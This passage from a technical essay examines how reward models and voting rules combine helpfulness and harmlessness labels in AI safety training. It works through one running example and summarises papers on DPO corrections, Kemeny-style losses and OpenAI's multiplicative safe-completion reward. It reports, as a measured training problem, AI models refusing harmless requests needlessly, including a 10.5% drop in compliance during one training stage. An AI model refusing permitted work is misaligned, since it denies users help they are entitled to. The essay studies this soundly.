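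A harder test asked models to prefer low-quality responses. On one dataset, Llama 3 Instruct with 8 billion parameters still picked the response that was better by ordinary standards in 86.5% of pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo did so in 30.9%. Pitis and colleagues conclude that models sometimes ignore added context entirely. A weak labeler asked about harmlessness might likewise give its usual preference. Its answers about helpfulness and harmlessness would then match too often, and the developer would undercount the pairs where the two conflict.

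The gains were smaller on human preferences that separate helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Stating the criterion raised the trained model's accuracy on these 222 samples from 88.7% to 91.9%, which is about seven more samples correct. Most of these prompts probably make the relevant criterion clear already.

Pitis and colleagues also derive a bound on the total error. Let Δ_z be the true difference in utility between two responses under context z, and p(z) the weight of that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. The overall difference Δ is the average of Δ_z over contexts, and

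|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error in judging under each context. The second is the error in guessing how much each context counts, and it grows as the preferences get stronger.

In the stop-sign case, J leads R by 5 points on helpfulness and trails by 5 on harmlessness, so with a weight of w = 0.6 on helpfulness, J is better by 1 point overall. Suppose a model estimates the two gaps as 4.5 and −5.5 and w as 0.5. Its overall estimate is −0.5, which is off by 1.5 and wrongly ranks R above J. The errors in the gaps contribute 0.5 to the bound, and the error in w contributes 1.0. If the labeler answers separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer sets w, which removes the error in w if the developer chooses the right value.

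A context can also be a description of a person. When GPT-4 Turbo labeled the test set according to five invented user profiles, the trained model agreed with those labels 52.8% of the time without a profile and 80.3% with the true one. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 labels, agreement was 76.2%. A labeler who gives helpfulness and harmlessness fixed weights could plausibly be summarised this way. No single profile would be right for a labeler who switches objectives between labels.

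The context can also be a safety policy. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with the response and scores the response under that policy. The policies in its training data vary in strictness, so a developer can change the standard by editing the text. The paper reports better trade-offs between safety and usefulness in chatbots trained with this reward model.

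### Two labels from the same annotator

Shirali and colleagues' method requires less. It uses ordinary labels and records which two labels came from the same person, but not who that person was. The two labels can be for different prompts.

They use the pairs to correct DPO. When annotators disagree strongly, preference probabilities lie closer to 50% than the average difference in their valuations implies. To a first approximation, the correction depends on the variance of that difference across annotators. Let q₁ be the chance that an annotator prefers J to R, and q₂ the chance that the same annotator would do so on two separate occasions. The variance estimate is

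V = (q₂ − q₁²) / σ′(Δ̄)²,

where Δ̄ is the average difference and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. A model trained on the linked labels estimates q₂, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

If 60% of annotators always judge by helpfulness and 40% always by harmlessness, q₁ and q₂ are both 0.6, and the numerator is 0.24. If one labeler switches at random with w = 0.6, q₂ is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and the numerator is zero, so the method would find no disagreement to correct. If that labeler instead keeps its objective for the second label a fraction k of the time and otherwise draws a new one, the numerator rises to 0.24k. Having a language model judge two comparisons in a single answer might raise k, though nobody has tested this.

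Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts and 40 responses. Ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle, and the corrected version moved toward those with the highest average value. Correction strengths above the theoretical value worked even better.

Their larger experiment tested a different method that needs a label from every type of annotator on every pair and trains only on pairs where they all agree. The researchers relabeled Anthropic's conversations as if there were three types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Compared with training on labels from random users, the method raised agreement with the average valuation from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

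The method works because even annotators with opposite preferences sometimes slip and agree. In principle, it would recover severity from one labeler who answers two questions. Suppose the labeler's slips follow the Bradley-Terry formula, J leads R by 5 on helpfulness, and R leads J by 9 on harmlessness. When the two answers agree, the odds that they favor J are e^(5−9), or about 1 to 55, which matches R's combined lead of 4. But the answers agree on only about 7 in 1,000 attempts, and both favor J about once in 8,000.

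Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss of this kind that finds the right chatbot must discard the cases where users disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and relabeling the data with the models' average score. For one labeler with two objectives, that amounts to asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

### Changing the voting rule

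A developer with only blended labels can still combine them differently. Copeland's rule scores a response by the number of rivals it beats in direct comparisons minus the number it loses to. Maximin scores a response by its lowest win rate against any rival. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. Like Borda, all three need only the win rates. Here are the scores at w = 0.6.

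| Rule | J | R | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | R |
| Copeland | +2 | 0 | −2 | J |
| Maximin | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | J |

Kemeny's rule also puts J first. With one comparison on each of the three pairs, the order J, R, B contradicts 0.8 labels on average, and R, J, B contradicts 1.0.

The ranking follows only the objective with the larger share, as it does when a student trains on the majority of many verdicts. Harmlessness therefore has no influence even when helpfulness's share is only w = 0.51.

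One advantage of these rules over Borda is that the threshold for J to overtake R stays at 1/2 whatever other replies are in the pool, so clumsy harmful answers can no longer help J. Under Borda, the threshold ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 in the earlier examples. In the pool with two clumsy harmful answers, a labeler with w = 0.45 would put J above R under Borda but below R under the other three rules.

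Majority rules can also match the labeler's own valuations better. On the stop-sign prompt at w = 0.6, those valuations favor J. All three majority rules would still choose J if its harmlessness were −100, even though its average would then be −35.2.

These rules are hard to use in ordinary training because they count wins, and a count doesn't change smoothly as the scores change. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose smooth approximations. Let Δ be the score gap between two responses, y be +1 or −1 depending on which one the labeler preferred, and τ set how sharp the boundary is. Their loss for Kemeny's rule is

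σ(−yΔ/τ).

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label that contradicts a score gap of 5 adds about 5 to the loss, and one that contradicts a gap of 10 adds about 10, so minority labels strongly push the scores closer together. The Kemeny loss for each label lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, either label would add about 1, so the model can keep contradicting the minority labels as the gap widens with almost no increase in loss.

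The Copeland loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where β sets how quickly the reward for a bigger gap levels off, and the last term stops the gap from growing without limit. The link to Copeland's rule is weaker than the name suggests. An and colleagues prove that the loss favors the majority winner on any single pair. Their result about Copeland scores counts wins among the model's own scores, not among the labels. Averaged over the labels on a pair, the loss also weighs that pair by its margin of victory, which Copeland's rule ignores and Kemeny's rule uses. Where the two rules disagree, it isn't clear that this loss would follow Copeland.

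They tested the losses on synthetic preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, with one freely adjustable score for each alternative. To simulate hidden context, they drew a context for each comparison and used its utilities to pick the winner. They varied the mixture of contexts and checked whether each loss chose the alternative that beats all the others in direct comparisons, when such an alternative existed. The Bradley-Terry loss often failed to. The Kemeny loss always succeeded, and the Copeland loss succeeded when that alternative's lead was stable.

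An and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry result a violation. In the three-reply example, the result ranks the refusal above a harmful answer that 60% of the labels favor, so a developer worried about jailbreaks may prefer this ranking. The experiments by An and colleagues use no text and no neural network with shared weights. They acknowledge that limited data and reinforcement learning could change the results.

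Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep a set of reward functions instead of merging the labels into one ranking. Their method treats each label as a pass-or-fail test and shuffles the labels. It discards every candidate function that fails the first test, then those that fail the second, and so on until one remains. If all the remaining functions fail a test, the method ignores that test. It repeats this with new shuffles to fill a pool of functions, changes them slightly with random noise, and starts again. For the jailbreak test, this took under an hour on one graphics processor.

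The researchers prove that without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no other policy satisfies all the same labels and more. A set built this way should therefore include good functions for both objectives. It will probably include others too, because the method has no information about which labels share an objective. Suppose the candidates include every possible order of J, R and B, all three pairs come up equally often, and w is 0.6. About 44% of selections would then follow the helpfulness order, 24% would follow the harmlessness order, and the other 32% would mix labels from both.

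A small amount of extra labeling could identify the useful functions. In a synthetic test, the researchers used a few labels from each hidden group, equal to 2% of the training set, to pick a function for that group, and recovered both groups' preferences. A developer with one weak labeler could ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately on a small sample, then use the answers to choose a function for each. Nobody has tried this on helpfulness and harmlessness data.

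None of these rules shows which objective produced a label. A developer who switches from Borda to Kemeny gets a different balance of helpfulness and harmlessness from the same labels, but cannot tell from the labels whether it is better.

### How developers combine the scores

OpenAI has published an explicit rule. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training used for GPT-5. One reward model scores a response's safety s from 0 to 1, where 0 is a severe or definite policy violation and values in between are borderline cases. Another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and a refusal can earn a high score by explaining itself well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product

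r = h · s.

Suppose J has h = 1, R has h = 0.6 and B has h = 0.1, and both refusals have s = 1. If J is a severe violation with s = 0, its reward h × s is 0, and R wins however helpful J is. A weighted sum would put J first if the weight v on h were above about 0.71. If J is the stop-sign article and s is 0.9, its reward is 0.9 and J wins. The product responds to severity, which Borda can't do.

It can do so because s is a graded score from a model that reads a written policy, and preference labels don't provide such a score. The balance between the objectives now depends on how h and s are scaled. If the policy treats an article as borderline and s is 0.5, R wins with h = 0.6 but loses with h = 0.4. A weak labeler who misses the harm and sets s to 0.9 would still give the reward to J.

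OpenAI compared this training with its earlier refusal training, which taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, and 87% of those from an otherwise matched model trained the old way. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%. They were also much more likely to prefer the new model when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

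Yuan and colleagues also measured how serious the failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained with refusals. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Even the matched comparison changed the example answers as well as the reward, so it doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed.

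Other methods combine scores with a sum or a minimum. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds up several scores, including non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Giving one of these four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final scores, while equal weights did best on two jailbreak benchmarks. So training may not work well for every v a developer might choose. Those benchmarks measure safety, so they don't show which weights are best for ordinary users.

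*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritises safety on harmful prompts and uses the lowest of the safety, honesty and usefulness scores on benign ones. Suppose a needless refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 1.0 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness. Its average is 0.7, close to the 0.8 of an answer that scores 0.8 on everything, but its minimum is 0.1. Someone must sort the prompts into harmful and benign beforehand, which is hardest for disguised jailbreak prompts.

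Developers can also limit harm, as Safe RLHF does, instead of weighing it against helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes that trade-off when the chatbot responds, so developers could adjust it without retraining the chatbot.

Other developers leave the rule implicit. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) discusses work to reduce refusals through "non-harmful compliance". According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic balanced the objectives without a formula, by preferring responses in training that both followed the policy and were more helpful. This ranks R above B, since both follow the policy and R is more helpful. It ranks R above J only if following the policy comes before helpfulness. Otherwise, the balance depends on the person or model that compared the responses.

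*Rufus-Air* (2026) is a recipe for training an open model. Its reinforcement learning stage uses prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One existing reward model scores the responses, and the recipe subtracts a penalty for length from the score. The trained model therefore learns whatever balance between helpfulness and harmlessness the reward model learned. The length penalty may favor short refusals over long harmful answers as a side effect.

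A model's balance between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones can shift during training, even when the judge is built to score responses to both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a judge. During reinforcement learning, the model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. In a later training stage, refusals fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%.
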